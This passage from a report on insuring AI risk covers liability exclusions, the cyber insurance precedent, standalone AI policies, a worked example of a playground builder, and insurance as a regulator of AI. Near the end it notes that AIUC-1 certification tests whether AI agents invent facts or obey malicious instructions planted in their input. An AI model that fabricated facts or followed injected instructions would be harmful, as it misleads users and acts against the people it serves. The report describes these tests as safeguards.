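The analysts separated two problems that are often both called "silent". Cyber risk is "unintended" when the policy doesn't make clear whether it covers the loss, and "unpriced" when the policy covers the loss but the insurer charged nothing for it. The unpriced kind typically arises when a cyberattack causes an ordinary insured event such as a fire. Most AI risk in a CGL policy looks unpriced. The contractor's coverage for a collapsed walkway is clear enough, and an insurer that wants to be paid for the added risk could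 raise the premium without changing the wording.

### How the separate cyber market grew

Businesses could buy dedicated cyber insurance well before NotPetya. Beiderman said in 2014 that ISO's form for such policies had been available for almost ten years. But customers were slow to buy cyber coverage. The share of one global broker's clients buying it rose from 26% in 2016 to 47% in 2020, according to GAO's *Cyber Insurance* (2021), a report by the US Congress's audit agency.

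Then ransomware claims surged. Insurance Journal's *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Keep Moderating, With Exception of Cyber* (2022) reported that US cyber prices rose 96% in the third quarter of 2021 and 130% in the fourth on Marsh's price index, and that many insurers sought to tighten their terms.

The table uses figures for US-based insurers from NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025). The last column shows premiums divided by the number of policies.

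| Year | Cyber premiums | Policies in force | Average premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2.75 billion | 4.02 million | $690 |
| 2021 | $4.83 billion | 3.75 million | $1,290 |
| 2022 | $7.26 billion | 3.91 million | $1,860 |
| 2023 | $7.25 billion | 4.37 million | $1,660 |
| 2024 | $7.08 billion | 4.37 million | $1,620 |

Premiums grew 75% in 2021, while the number of policies in force fell by about 7% from the end of 2020 to the end of 2021. The growth therefore came from higher premiums per policy. Premiums per policy also vary widely. In 2024, over half of policies were small additions to other insurance that together brought in only 4% of premiums.

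US cyber insurance premiums, including those collected by foreign surplus lines insurers, totaled $9.14 billion in 2024, down 7% from 2023. Global premiums passed $16 billion in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026). The rating agency Fitch noted in *Cyber-Insurance Growth Brings Rising Underwriting Risks* (2026) that cyber still brings in only about 1% of total premiums.

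Terms have since become easier for buyers. The NAIC reported that many companies have sought higher limits and smaller deductibles. Prices fell for an eighth consecutive quarter in early 2026, even though insurers' losses rose to 53% of premiums in 2025, according to AM Best figures in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium, More Third-Party Claims Hit Loss* (2026). AM Best, a rating agency, said insurers would struggle to bring that percentage down while prices kept falling. Its analyst Christopher Graham told Reinsurance News that the earlier ransomware surge had led to "an immediate increase in pricing". Businesses that budget for today's low prices could face another sharp increase.

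The market also moved away from state oversight. Surplus lines insurers wrote 27% of US-based insurers' cyber premiums in 2019 and 61% in 2024. If AI insurance develops in the same way, a business that loses coverage under a state-reviewed policy may have to replace that coverage with a policy no state has reviewed.

### Comparing AI with cyber

AI risk most resembles silent cyber risk in that one supplier's fault can reach many businesses. NotPetya entered company networks through an ordinary update to M.E.Doc software. A flawed update from an AI model provider could spread in the same way, even without an attacker. In a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Bateman wrote that NotPetya showed the potential for losses to accumulate across many policies was higher than people had recognized.

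NotPetya infected hundreds of organizations, but two of them accounted for more than 80% of what PCS expected insurers to pay. Verisk compared the cost to insurers from all the others with that of a bad hailstorm in a single state. The WannaCry attack a month earlier caused $4 billion of economic damage but cost insurers only $50 million to $60 million. An event can hurt many businesses and still cost insurers little if few of the victims have insurance that covers it.

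NotPetya damaged policyholders' own systems. Merck notified its insurers the month after the attack, and the main question was whether an exclusion applied. If a faulty AI model injured people, the claims would reach commercial general liability (CGL) insurers through lawsuits, in which each injured person would have to show that a particular business was legally responsible. Those claims would arrive more slowly than Merck's, and some would fail. NotPetya supports insurers' concern about shared suppliers, but it is a poor guide to how much a fault in a shared AI model would cost under CGL policies.

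Insurers had also already seen NotPetya's losses when Lloyd's acted. There is no sign yet of a similar AI loss. Doyle has remarked that AI claims have been few, and Lyons describes AI as having "little loss history". Both statements would be odd after a $3 billion event.

#### Where the boundary lies

A cyberattack is usually easier to identify than AI's contribution to a loss. Investigators can often establish when an intrusion happened and where the attacker got in, and they can study the malware. The only trace of a chatbot's suggestion may be a sentence that an employee copied into a work plan.

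The 2014 exclusions also applied only to particular harms, such as disclosing confidential information, so an insurer could usually recognize an excluded claim from the complaint. CG 40 47 applies to a tool that might have contributed to almost any harm. Fenwick describes a related problem, "classification risk", in which the same AI system can lead to a software, discrimination or privacy claim, depending on how the injured party describes what happened.

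Cyber's boundary is not always clear either. Lloyd's defined cyber risk to include accidental acts and lost data as well as attacks, so it could include an employee deleting the wrong file. Insurers and policyholders argued for more than five years over whether NotPetya was warlike. Still, nobody in the Merck case disputed that malware had caused the damage, whereas proving that AI caused a loss may be the hardest step.

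#### How many kinds of insurance are involved

AI claims are spread over several kinds of insurance, as silent cyber claims were to a lesser degree. NotPetya led mainly to property claims, but Artemis reported small losses under errors and omissions policies and kidnap and ransom policies. FedEx shareholders also sued over the attack's effect on its subsidiary TNT Express, which raised the possibility of a directors and officers claim two years after the attack.

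AI exclusions could also weaken the insurance that businesses bought to fill the gap in their cyber coverage. Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, warns that a broad AI exclusion in a cyber policy would let the insurer contest a claim because an AI tool was involved, even when human error was the main cause.

### Whether new insurance follows an exclusion

In the hopeful reading of the precedent, insurers exclude a risk from standard policies and then sell coverage for it in a better product. The insurers behind the AI filings have done this with cyber risk. Chubb and Travelers were the two largest US-based cyber insurers in 2024, each with more than $500 million in premiums, and Berkshire Hathaway ranked 14th.

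Dedicated cyber policies appeared about a decade before ISO's exclusions, and the market grew fastest seven years after them, during the ransomware surge, so the dates don't show that the exclusions created the market. Ransomware mostly harms the business that is attacked, which gave owners a reason to insure against their own losses. Liability coverage for injuries caused by AI is harder to sell because the owner may never have seen such a claim.

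Cyber policies were also already on sale when ISO excluded data breaches, whereas Trades Coverage found no equivalent for contractors from an admitted insurer. The cyber precedent suggests that such a product could appear and eventually become cheap, but it gives no reason to expect one by a contractor's next renewal. Even after cyber insurance had been available for more than a decade, fewer than half of that global broker's clients had bought it.

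## What businesses did at their 2026 renewals and what they could buy instead

Most businesses seem to have renewed their liability insurance in 2026 without buying separate AI coverage. No one appears to have published figures on how many found an AI exclusion in their renewal offer, how many asked the insurer to remove it, or how many succeeded. The evidence is a few surveys, remarks by people who sell insurance or serve insurers, and advice from lawyers.

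In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance decision-makers in six countries, more than 90% saw a need for coverage tailored to AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it, CSIS reported. The Geneva Association found that interest tended to be higher among firms that used generative AI extensively. But the survey came out in October 2025, before ISO's exclusions took effect, and it didn't measure what businesses bought.

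A year later, Neil Kessler, who heads the wholesale broker CRC Specialty, expected AI insurance to be harder to sell. Businesses recognize the exposure, but it may take real losses to persuade them to budget for coverage (Snape, 2026, *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*).

### Insurers that neither exclude nor cover AI

Many businesses may have had no AI exclusion to respond to. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the think tank RAND reviewed insurers' SERFF filings, AI incident databases, federal lawsuit records and state laws for *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 16, 2026. The largest group of insurers they identified had policies that neither excluded AI nor expressly covered it, according to Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (2026).

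The RAND researchers used insurers' filings to identify those that exclude AI, then inferred that the rest were silent on AI. This could overcount silent insurers, because some insurers can attach an exclusion without filing it themselves. RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted the ISO exclusions. It also noted that an insurer can exclude AI in one kind of policy and be silent in another.

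The researchers concluded that when a policy doesn't mention AI, coverage remains possible but disputes are more likely. A CGL policy of this kind would still fairly clearly cover a visitor's injury from a badly planned walkway. Coverage is less certain under a cyber policy, where the insurer may pay only if the AI failure counts as a security incident.

RAND's data also suggest why buyers feel little urgency. Of 249 generative AI lawsuits in one database, 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models. Of 713 public incidents in another, 599 (84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes. Few cases in either database resemble a claim that a roofer or a hotel owner might face.

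### How large companies could respond

A large company usually has a risk manager who reads the renewal offer and a broker who can ask for changes. Lawyers advise such companies to negotiate. Dubose and Van Houten (2026) write in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* that policies are often negotiable and that a company can ask its insurer to remove or revise terms at renewal. Their law firm, Haynes Boone, helps dozens of clients do this every year. A company's chances of success depend on its relationship with the underwriter, how much its business matters to the insurer and how large a change it wants. The firm's experience covers all kinds of policy terms, so it doesn't show how often insurers agree to change AI terms.

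#### Deleting or narrowing the exclusion

The simplest request is for the insurer to delete the exclusion, which it can easily do because ISO's forms are optional. The best evidence that asking can work is that one unnamed US insurer withdrew its exclusion after brokers objected.

Deleting an AI exclusion helps some companies less than others. Many CGL policies separately exclude injuries arising out of services connected with selling or supplying computer software, according to *AI Blind Spot*, a guide for boards from the law firm Taft. A company that sells a chatbot could persuade its insurer to drop CG 40 47 and still have no coverage if a customer is injured by following the chatbot's bad advice.

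If the insurer refuses to delete CG 40 47, the company can ask for CG 40 48, which applies only to Coverage B. This would suit a manufacturer much better than an advertising agency. The manufacturer mainly needs coverage for injuries, which it would keep, while the agency's most likely claims are over what it publishes.

A company could also ask its insurer to restore coverage for particular AI uses that it has disclosed and had audited. No named business appears to have obtained such an exception in a CGL policy. Suppose a hospital group wants to exempt a chatbot that books appointments. CG 40 47 has no space for listing exempt tools, so the insurer would have to write its own wording, and an admitted insurer might have to file that wording with the state. The parties would also have to decide whether the exception still applied after the vendor replaced the underlying model. Describing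 the exempt task instead of the model version would make this easier.

#### Moving to another insurer

No published figures show how many businesses changed insurers because of an AI exclusion. Businesses that want to switch still have some choice, because not all the insurance groups that filed AI exclusions have started using them, according to Phillips.

Moving does not cost a business its occurrence-based coverage for past injuries, but the new insurer could attach an exclusion a year later.

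Some AI risks are moving to surplus lines insurers. In *AI should inform underwriting decisions, not make them* (Sellers, 2026), Justin Camara, head of US business at the specialty insurer CFC, says AI, digital business models and the limits of state regulation are driving this move. CFC sells this kind of coverage. A new AI company may go straight to a surplus lines insurer without first losing a standard policy.

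#### Captives

Some large companies insure themselves through a captive, an insurer they own. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored this option, and Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and platform liability since the 2010s, according to CSIS. OpenAI had reportedly secured up to $300 million of coverage for emerging AI risks, far less than the billions plaintiffs were seeking.

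These companies are AI developers facing very large lawsuits, so their choices are weak evidence of how a supermarket chain or a car-parts maker responded to CG 40 47.

A captive also transfers less risk than ordinary insurance. If a manufacturer puts $5 million into a captive and later owes $3 million for an injury, the captive pays, but the manufacturer's group is still $3 million poorer. The captive does ensure that the group has set money aside. It can also give the group access to reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. If the captive had bought reinsurance for losses above $1 million, the reinsurer would pay $2 million of the $3 million.

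#### Shifting the risk to AI vendors

Companies can try to make the AI vendor pay for losses its product causes, but the large vendors' standard terms mostly leave those losses with the customer. CSIS found that large companies routinely report accepting terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because only a few developers sell the most capable models.

The main exception is intellectual property, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google agree to protect customers against certain claims. These promises do not cover bodily injury, defamation or employment discrimination, which remain subject to the usual cap of 12 months' fees. The vendors therefore cover a loss that CGL policies mostly never insured, but leave customers exposed to claims for the injuries that CG 40 47 excludes.

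A smaller vendor may agree to broader terms to win a sale, but its own insurance may not cover what it promised. Armilla, which sells AI insurance, advises businesses to ask whether their technology E&O policy excludes liability they have accepted by contract. If it does, a vendor with few assets may be able to pay very little of a $2 million loss it promised to cover for a customer.

### Why small firms have fewer choices

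Small firms often depend on a broker to notice an exclusion. In November, Lucas (2026) told brokers in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that most of their clients had not checked their coverage. The same month, Erin Kenneally of DLTASKOP told Hinton that most companies had not bought AI policies and had lost protection "unbeknownst to them", often without notice.

Kenneally is probably right that many owners don't know what their policies exclude. Her claim that most have already lost protection is harder to accept, because no one has counted the policies with an exclusion, and RAND found that the largest group of insurers was silent on AI. Kenneally herself told Hinton that insurers may not have implemented the exclusions they filed.

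Small firms are the likely buyers of policies that could carry the exclusions. Rosanes reported that 3,955 of the 4,078 records Trades Coverage found (97%) were for kinds of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly buy. If an insurer attaches the exclusion, a small firm has little bargaining power. An underwriter might revise a form for a customer paying $400,000 a year but is less likely to do so for one paying $4,000.

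Most small firms can't afford a captive, and a roofer can't expect to renegotiate OpenAI's standard contract. Small firms can still look for another insurer, use AI less in risky work, or buy coverage for what the CGL policy excludes.

#### The missing product for contractors

Contractors have particular trouble replacing the coverage. Trades Coverage found that no admitted insurer sells them a standalone policy for the excluded AI losses. RAND's September report found no standalone AI policy filed in the admitted market, which suggests that other businesses face the same gap.

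The closest alternative is AI liability coverage for small businesses from HSB, a specialty insurer in the Munich Re group. HSB's partner insurers add the coverage to their business policies, subject to regulators' approval, and HSB doesn't offer it directly, according to Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses*. A contractor can therefore buy it only if its own insurer, or one it is willing to move to, is a partner.

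HSB's AI liability insurance is an unusually close match for what the ISO exclusion removes. According to Jones, in *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*, it pays for defense, settlements and judgments when others allege bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury from the business's use of AI, and it is available in every state.

Partner insurers can approve limits of up to $100,000 themselves, which may be too little for a serious injury. If a balcony falls on a passerby who wins $900,000, a $100,000 policy would leave at least $800,000 unpaid. HSB might approve a higher limit if it reviews the application.

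HSB illustrates the coverage with a cleaning robot that misreads its surroundings and hits a customer. ISO's exclusion, CG 40 47, probably wouldn't apply to that accident, because a robot that only senses and steers does not create content. A shop with the exclusion could still claim under its CGL policy. HSB's coverage would be more useful if the shop's chatbot had told a customer to mix two dangerous cleaning products.

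### What standalone AI policies pay for

Businesses that want higher limits mostly have to look to specialty insurers. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 26 AI insurance products, existing kinds of policy and exclusions, and counted 14 products and endorsements that expressly cover some AI losses. They relied mostly on what insurers publicly claim to cover, and warn that they would have found much less coverage if they had required evidence from actual policies.

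Coverage for injury claims needs the most careful checking. The Geneva Association published a table, adapted from the broker Aon's work, that sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of corporate insurance. According to CSIS, only 13 of the 112 combinations were "available" and nine were "limited". Bodily injury and property damage from AI defects were available under CGL and product liability insurance, where ISO's forms now let insurers exclude generative AI. The other 90 combinations are not all gaps in a business's coverage, since nobody would expect a cyber policy to pay for a patent dispute that another policy might cover.

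#### Liability for AI errors

Armilla arranges insurance on behalf of Lloyd's underwriters. It says its policy pays legal costs and the resulting liability when an AI system fails to perform as intended, makes a critical error or produces false information that leads to damages. In January, Armilla raised the maximum limit to $25 million per organization (Armilla (2026)). Some liability policies pay only for financial loss, so whether a contractor could claim for a collapsed walkway depends on how the policy defines "damages".

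Testudo covers claims that others bring against a customer over AI-generated outputs, up to $9.25 million per customer, according to Atrium, one of the insurers behind it. Its customers are medium-sized and large companies that use generative AI, according to CSIS. The policy is meant to fill the gap left by the new CGL exclusions, but buyers still have to check whether it covers physical injury.

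The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million in coverage for failures of AI agents, though a small applicant may be offered much less. It ties its coverage to an audit. Its customers include ElevenLabs, which makes voice-generating software.

The Information identified Corgi, Embroker and Mayflower Specialty among the other sellers, according to PYMNTS, which does not report what triggers payment under each policy. The insurance broker Founder Shield sells a generative AI policy from Lloyd's insurers. The policy includes a duty to defend, which matters to a business whose CGL insurer has refused to provide a lawyer.

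Founder Shield's policy and Testudo's are both claims-made, unlike the occurrence-based CGL coverage they are meant to replace. Suppose a contractor uses an AI drawing in 2026, a staircase built from it injures someone in 2027, and the person sues in 2029. An occurrence-based CGL policy from 2027 would apply if it had no AI exclusion. A claims-made AI policy generally has to be in force in 2029 and must also cover work done in 2026. The contractor would have to keep paying for AI coverage long after finishing the staircase, or buy extra time to report claims.

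#### Guarantees of a model's performance

Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018. Munich Re and the customer agree on a measure of how well a particular AI system should perform, and Munich Re pays if the system does worse. Leung and colleagues describe it as support for a guarantee the customer gives its own clients.

For example, a company might promise lenders that its mortgage-screening software will err in no more than 3% of cases. If the error rate reaches 5%, the company owes the lenders compensation under the guarantee, and Munich Re pays according to its contract. No one has to prove negligence. The arrangement suits a vendor that can measure its system's performance. It would do little for a builder who got one wrong answer from a general-purpose chatbot, and it is not designed to compensate an injured visitor.

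According to Hinton's account of the RAND report, Munich Re offers a wider range of AI coverage, including for losses from bias, privacy violations and harmful content. Its AI policies may therefore not all work like aiSure.

#### Prices and limits compared

The Information's ranges are still the best guide to price, with limits of $2 million to $50 million and yearly premiums of a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. They don't show which premiums go with which limits, so readers can't use them to calculate a price per million dollars of coverage. The cheapest policy might have a low limit or be for a very small business.

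The table compares the main types of coverage. The entries on injury and damage reflect typical terms, and an individual policy may differ.

| Type of coverage | What triggers payment | Limit | Price | Injury and property damage | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone AI liability, such as Armilla, Testudo and AIUC | A claim over an AI error, output or agent failure | Up to $9.25 million (Testudo), $25 million (Armilla) or $50 million (AIUC) | Within the range The Information reported | Depends on the definition of damages | Claims made after a claims-made policy ends |
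| Performance guarantee, such as aiSure | A model performs worse than agreed | Set for each contract | Set for each contract | Not its purpose | Mistakes outside the agreed measure |
| HSB addition to a small-business policy | A claim of injury, damage or advertising injury from the business's use of AI | Partners can approve up to $100,000 | Charged through the partner's policy | Yes | The part of a large award above the limit |
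| Cyber policy with AI wording | Usually a security failure, data breach or fraud | Policy limit, or a lower one for AI | Sometimes part of the standard premium | Usually no | Wrong answers from a system that no one has attacked |
| E&O policy with AI wording | A professional mistake that costs a client money | Policy limit, or a lower one for AI | Part of the E&O premium or an addition to it | Often no | Accidents unrelated to professional services |

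No product in Leung and colleagues' survey expressly covered losses from employees' use of unapproved AI tools. A business may not know about such use when it answers an insurer's questions. None of the products covered the combined losses of many insurers' customers after a single model failed. That gap is a problem for insurers, who could respond by lowering limits or raising prices for businesses.

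### AI wording in cyber and E&O policies

Some insurers add AI coverage to policies that businesses already buy. CSIS reported that CFC did so across seven product lines in June 2026. Chubb has sought to exclude AI from general liability policies, but Leung and colleagues also list it among the insurers for a cyber insurance program for Google Cloud customers. That program added AI wording in May 2025. An insurer can reasonably do both, since a cyber policy for cloud customers gives it better information about the technology and a premium for the risk.

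Cyber insurance does not usually cover an AI system's mistakes. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, explains that these policies typically respond to security incidents or breaches of personal data. If a chatbot invents a fact about a customer and the customer sues, the claim doesn't arise from a break-in. Kenneally found a similar mismatch in security practice when she reviewed 357 public AI incidents. She judged that none of the standard cyber controls would have helped in 329 of them (92%).

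AI wording can widen a cyber policy, but how much depends on the insurer's terms. Axa XL's addition applies only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative AI models. CSIS points out that this leaves out companies using a service such as ChatGPT. Coalition expressly covers AI-related security failures and fraudulent payment instructions, including those that use deepfakes. Its separate deepfake coverage, announced in December 2025, pays the cost of responding to a fake, but recovering stolen money may depend on other policy wording.

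A group of security chiefs advised companies to check how their cyber and technology E&O policies define a "user". If the definition covers only employees and contractors, an insurer might refuse to pay when an AI agent with a valid password deletes a customer's records.

Insurers are also setting lower limits for AI losses within cyber and E&O policies. A company with $5 million of cyber insurance might have only $250,000 of coverage for AI losses, and could wrongly assume that the full $5 million applies.

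E&O insurance comes closer to covering bad advice, because it already applies to professional mistakes. An accountant who relies on an AI tool and files a client's taxes incorrectly could have a claim under an ordinary E&O policy. But some E&O policies now exclude AI too. Leung and colleagues describe policies for architects and other design professionals that exclude AI-generated specifications, code and drawings. An architect could lose AI coverage under both E&O and CGL insurance in the same year.

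According to Fenwick, insurers whose policies did not mention AI are adding express coverage in some cases but, "more commonly", exclusions.

### A playground builder with four policies

Suppose a 30-person company designs and installs playgrounds. At its 2026 renewal, the CGL insurer attaches CG 40 47. The owner reads it, asks the insurer to delete it and receives a refusal. The owner then buys three more policies, leaving the company with the following coverage:

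- A CGL policy with a $1 million limit and CG 40 47.
- A cyber policy with a $1 million limit, of which no more than $250,000 applies to payment fraud.
- An E&O policy with a $1 million limit and no AI exclusion. It covers clients' financial losses but not injuries or property damage.
- A claims-made AI liability policy with a $2 million limit. It includes bodily injury and advertising injury, but only from AI tools the company listed in its application.

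The terms are hypothetical, but each resembles a feature of policies now on sale or illustrates a question buyers need to ask. The table treats each loss separately and ignores deductibles.

| Loss | Amount | Who pays | Still uninsured |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor trips over a shovel at a building site | $300,000 | CGL insurer | Nothing |
| An AI-written advertisement copies a rival's slogan | $150,000 | AI insurer | Nothing |
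| An AI-assisted design has to be redone, costing a school money | $200,000 | E&O insurer | Nothing |
| A deepfake of the owner persuades a bookkeeper to send money to thieves | $400,000 | Cyber insurer, up to $250,000 | $150,000 |
| AI-written assembly instructions omit a bolt, and a swing injures a child | $3 million | AI insurer, up to $2 million | $1 million |
| An employee writes faulty instructions with an unlisted chatbot, and a slide injures a child | $500,000 | No one | $500,000 |
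| An AI tool underprices a job | $80,000 | No one | $80,000 |
| A child hurt by an AI-designed climbing frame sues after the AI policy has ended | $600,000 | No one | $600,000 |

The underpriced job is an ordinary business loss that the company had no insurance for before the exclusion. The stolen money is a problem with the cyber policy's limit, and CG 40 47 doesn't affect it either. The exclusion does affect the three injured children's claims, because without it the CGL insurer would have paid up to $1 million for each.

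The result depends heavily on whether the AI policy covers bodily injury. If the company had bought one that pays only for financial loss, none of the owner's four policies would cover the $3 million swing injury, the most serious claim.

Even claims that appear covered could lead to a dispute between insurers. Suppose the swing fell partly because the instructions omitted a bolt and partly because an installer left another loose. The CGL insurer might blame the AI instructions, while the AI insurer blames the installer. Armilla suggests asking before buying whether a policy defines how to determine that AI caused a loss or leaves that decision to the insurer when a claim arrives. Kenneally told Hinton that some newer products set rules in advance for dividing a loss between AI coverage and a cyber or E&O policy. The playground company, however, would need such a rule between its AI and CGL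 policies.

The company might have done better by persuading its CGL insurer to replace CG 40 47 with CG 40 48. The CGL policy would then cover the $500,000 slide injury in full, since it doesn't require the company to list its AI tools. It would also cover the $600,000 climbing frame injury if the child was hurt while the policy was in force, even though the lawsuit came later. The CGL insurer's $1 million and the AI insurer's $2 million could together cover the whole swing claim.

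## Whether insurers now act as regulators of AI

A few specialty insurers test AI systems and make coverage depend on the results, so they regulate AI in a small way. An insurer that excludes AI sets no standard, although the exclusion may still change how a business behaves. CSIS counts both practices as regulation when it calls insurance the "most important de facto regulator" of AI use in the United States, and describes most of the industry as "regulating by withdrawal".

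Government rules leave room for insurers to act as regulators of AI. *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that Congress has stalled on AI legislation and that states have turned from broad bills to narrower ones on subjects such as children's use of chatbots and employers' use of AI. But state lawmakers introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, so insurers are not the only ones setting rules.

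### The case for regulation by insurance

Legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue think insurers can overcome moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take less care because someone else will pay. In a 2012 paper, which they condensed for the Cato Institute, they argue that insurers often know more about risk than government agencies do and have a direct financial interest in preventing losses. In *Insuring AI*, Lior applies the idea to AI and describes insurance as a way to "incentivize and channel" the behavior of the companies it covers.

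Suppose a pharmacy chain wants insurance for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The insurer has several ways to make the chatbot safer.

An insurer can refuse to cover a business until it stops its chatbot from recommending doses of medicine. Refusal is most powerful when a business can't operate without insurance. In 2012, the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so the tankers could not unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply, according to CSIS.

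The insurer can also base the premium on risk. It might charge $80,000 a year for the chatbot as it is, or $50,000 if a pharmacist reviews every answer about doses. A chain that can arrange the review for $20,000 will do so, while one that would need $40,000 will pay the higher premium. Ben-Shahar and Logue prefer this to a uniform rule because each business can weigh the cost of a precaution against the discount. Car insurers have often given a 20% discount to drivers who install Lojack, a device that helps police find stolen cars.

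An insurer can require a policyholder to meet a published standard or pass an audit. Fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and it still writes model fire codes. The codes have no legal force until governments adopt them, but insurers encourage adoption by setting premiums according to how strictly each community enforces them.

Inspection lets the insurer check what customers tell it. Pollution insurers send engineers to inspect landfills, and product liability insurers review designs and warnings. The pharmacy chain's insurer could ask the chatbot hundreds of test questions. If the chain lied on its application, the insurer could cancel the policy and refuse to pay a claim.

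Finally, insurers can pay for prevention. A single insurer has little reason to fund research that also helps its rivals, but insurers can share the cost. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests have influenced vehicle design for decades.

Ben-Shahar and Logue's best evidence comes from workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees hurt at work. Insurers charge employers with bad injury records more, and the scholars cite direct evidence that this has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. A large employer has enough injuries for insurers to judge its safety from its record. A roofer who uses a chatbot may go decades without an AI-related claim, so basing premiums on past claims would work poorly.

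The argument that insurance can govern AI depends on five premises:

- Businesses expect to pay for the harm their AI causes, so they want insurance.
- Insurers can tell careful customers from careless ones at a reasonable cost.
- Insurers know which precautions prevent losses.
- They reward those precautions even when a competitor asks fewer questions.
- The precautions prevent more harm than the carelessness that coverage encourages.

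Liability law largely determines whether the first premise holds. The Institute for Law & AI's comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), warn that insurance is unlikely to make companies bear the costs of their AI unless the law makes them liable. Insurers therefore also have little reason to prevent harms that rarely lead to claims, such as the spread of political misinformation.

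The last premise is the most disputed. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, says insurers have a "net regulatory effect" only if their efforts outweigh the moral hazard they create. If coverage leads the pharmacy to drop its weekly chatbot checks and the insurer then makes it restore them, customers are no safer than before the pharmacy bought insurance. Legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers often do more than offset this moral hazard. Trout cites their examples of insurers that underpriced risk to win customers or encouraged policyholders to avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information.

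### Safety conditions for AI coverage

The most detailed conditions come from AIUC, the company that insures AI agents. Its AIUC-1 standard has more than 50 requirements in six areas, including security, reliability and data privacy (Zeltser, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*). An outside auditor collects evidence each year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. When the company launched publicly in July 2025, it said its prices would reflect how safe a system is (Fortune, 2025).

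ElevenLabs was the first company to obtain a policy backed by AIUC-1 certification. Certification puts AI systems through more than 5,000 simulated failures and attacks, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Some test whether an agent invents facts, and others test whether it obeys malicious instructions planted in its input. This is much closer to Ben-Shahar and Logue's model than an exclusion is, because ElevenLabs had to show how its agents behave before it could buy coverage.

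Other insurers require less or run narrower tests. Munich Re evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring its performance, and Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about how a business governs its AI, according to CSIS. Questions cost less than tests, but a business can answer honestly and still be wrong about what its system does.

Zeltser identifies several weaknesses in AIUC-1. The standard does not define "AI agent", so a company chooses which of its systems to certify. The company also chooses its auditor, and it can meet some of the requirements on safety and effects on society with documents alone. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, which gives it a commercial reason to pass applicants. Zeltser compares AIUC to credit rating agencies, whose inflated ratings of the companies that paid them contributed to the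 2008 financial crisis.

AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself. ElevenLabs credited "leading insurers" with underwriting its coverage, so other companies may bear a large share. AIUC could answer the criticism with claims data showing certified agents cause fewer losses than similar uncertified ones, but no one appears to have published any.

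Insurers have a commercial reason to develop such tests. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes how traditional business such as car insurance could shrink while coverage for AI agents grows. For now the products are small. Their conditions apply only to companies that choose to buy them, and the typical roofer or restaurant has never had to answer an insurer's questions about AI.

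### What cyber insurance did for security

Supporters of regulation by insurance often point to cyber insurance. Tech Policy Press credits insurers' fears in the 2010s with making safeguards such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) standard in industry. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* calls cyber insurers' requirements "central motivators for improved security" and proposes that AI insurers use existing guidance, such as the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the same way.

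Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studies cyber insurance, read the history very differently in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025). They recount that the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in October 2012 to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would use their claims data to identify the best safeguards and offer discounts to companies that adopted them. The market grew, but insurers mostly set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that spent heavily on security might pay the same as a careless competitor.

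Insurers relied on long questionnaires because thorough technical inspections were expensive. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. According to Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), brokers and clients also pressed insurers to keep assessments light, and an insurer that asked for more could lose customers.

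Insurers also learned less from claims than officials had expected. Lawsuits were often the largest direct cost of a data breach in the early years. A 2015 Ponemon Institute study put average legal costs at $1.07 million per breached company, compared with $990,000 for detection and investigation and $170,000 for notifying customers. Insurers therefore concentrated on limiting liability. The lawyers they hired sometimes didn't want investigators to record which safeguards had failed, because plaintiffs might obtain the reports. The later ransomware surge caught insurers by surprise.

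Schwarcz and Wolff give good reasons to doubt that cyber insurance did much for security, but neither of their articles compares break-ins at insured companies with those at similar uninsured ones. Such a comparison would have to account for companies buying insurance because they expect attacks. The spread of multi-factor authentication is also hard to credit to insurers alone, since regulators and software vendors had reasons to promote it too.

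Cyber insurers' record may have improved later. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) says that insurers became better at recommending safeguards as data accumulated. Regulators also became more active after a cyberattack on a major US oil pipeline, so the insurers' contribution is harder to isolate. CSIS credits cyber insurers with deciding what corporate security looked like in practice, but also says the market never developed the checks that would have let them "discipline risk rather than merely price it". The second statement fits Schwarcz and Wolff's account better.

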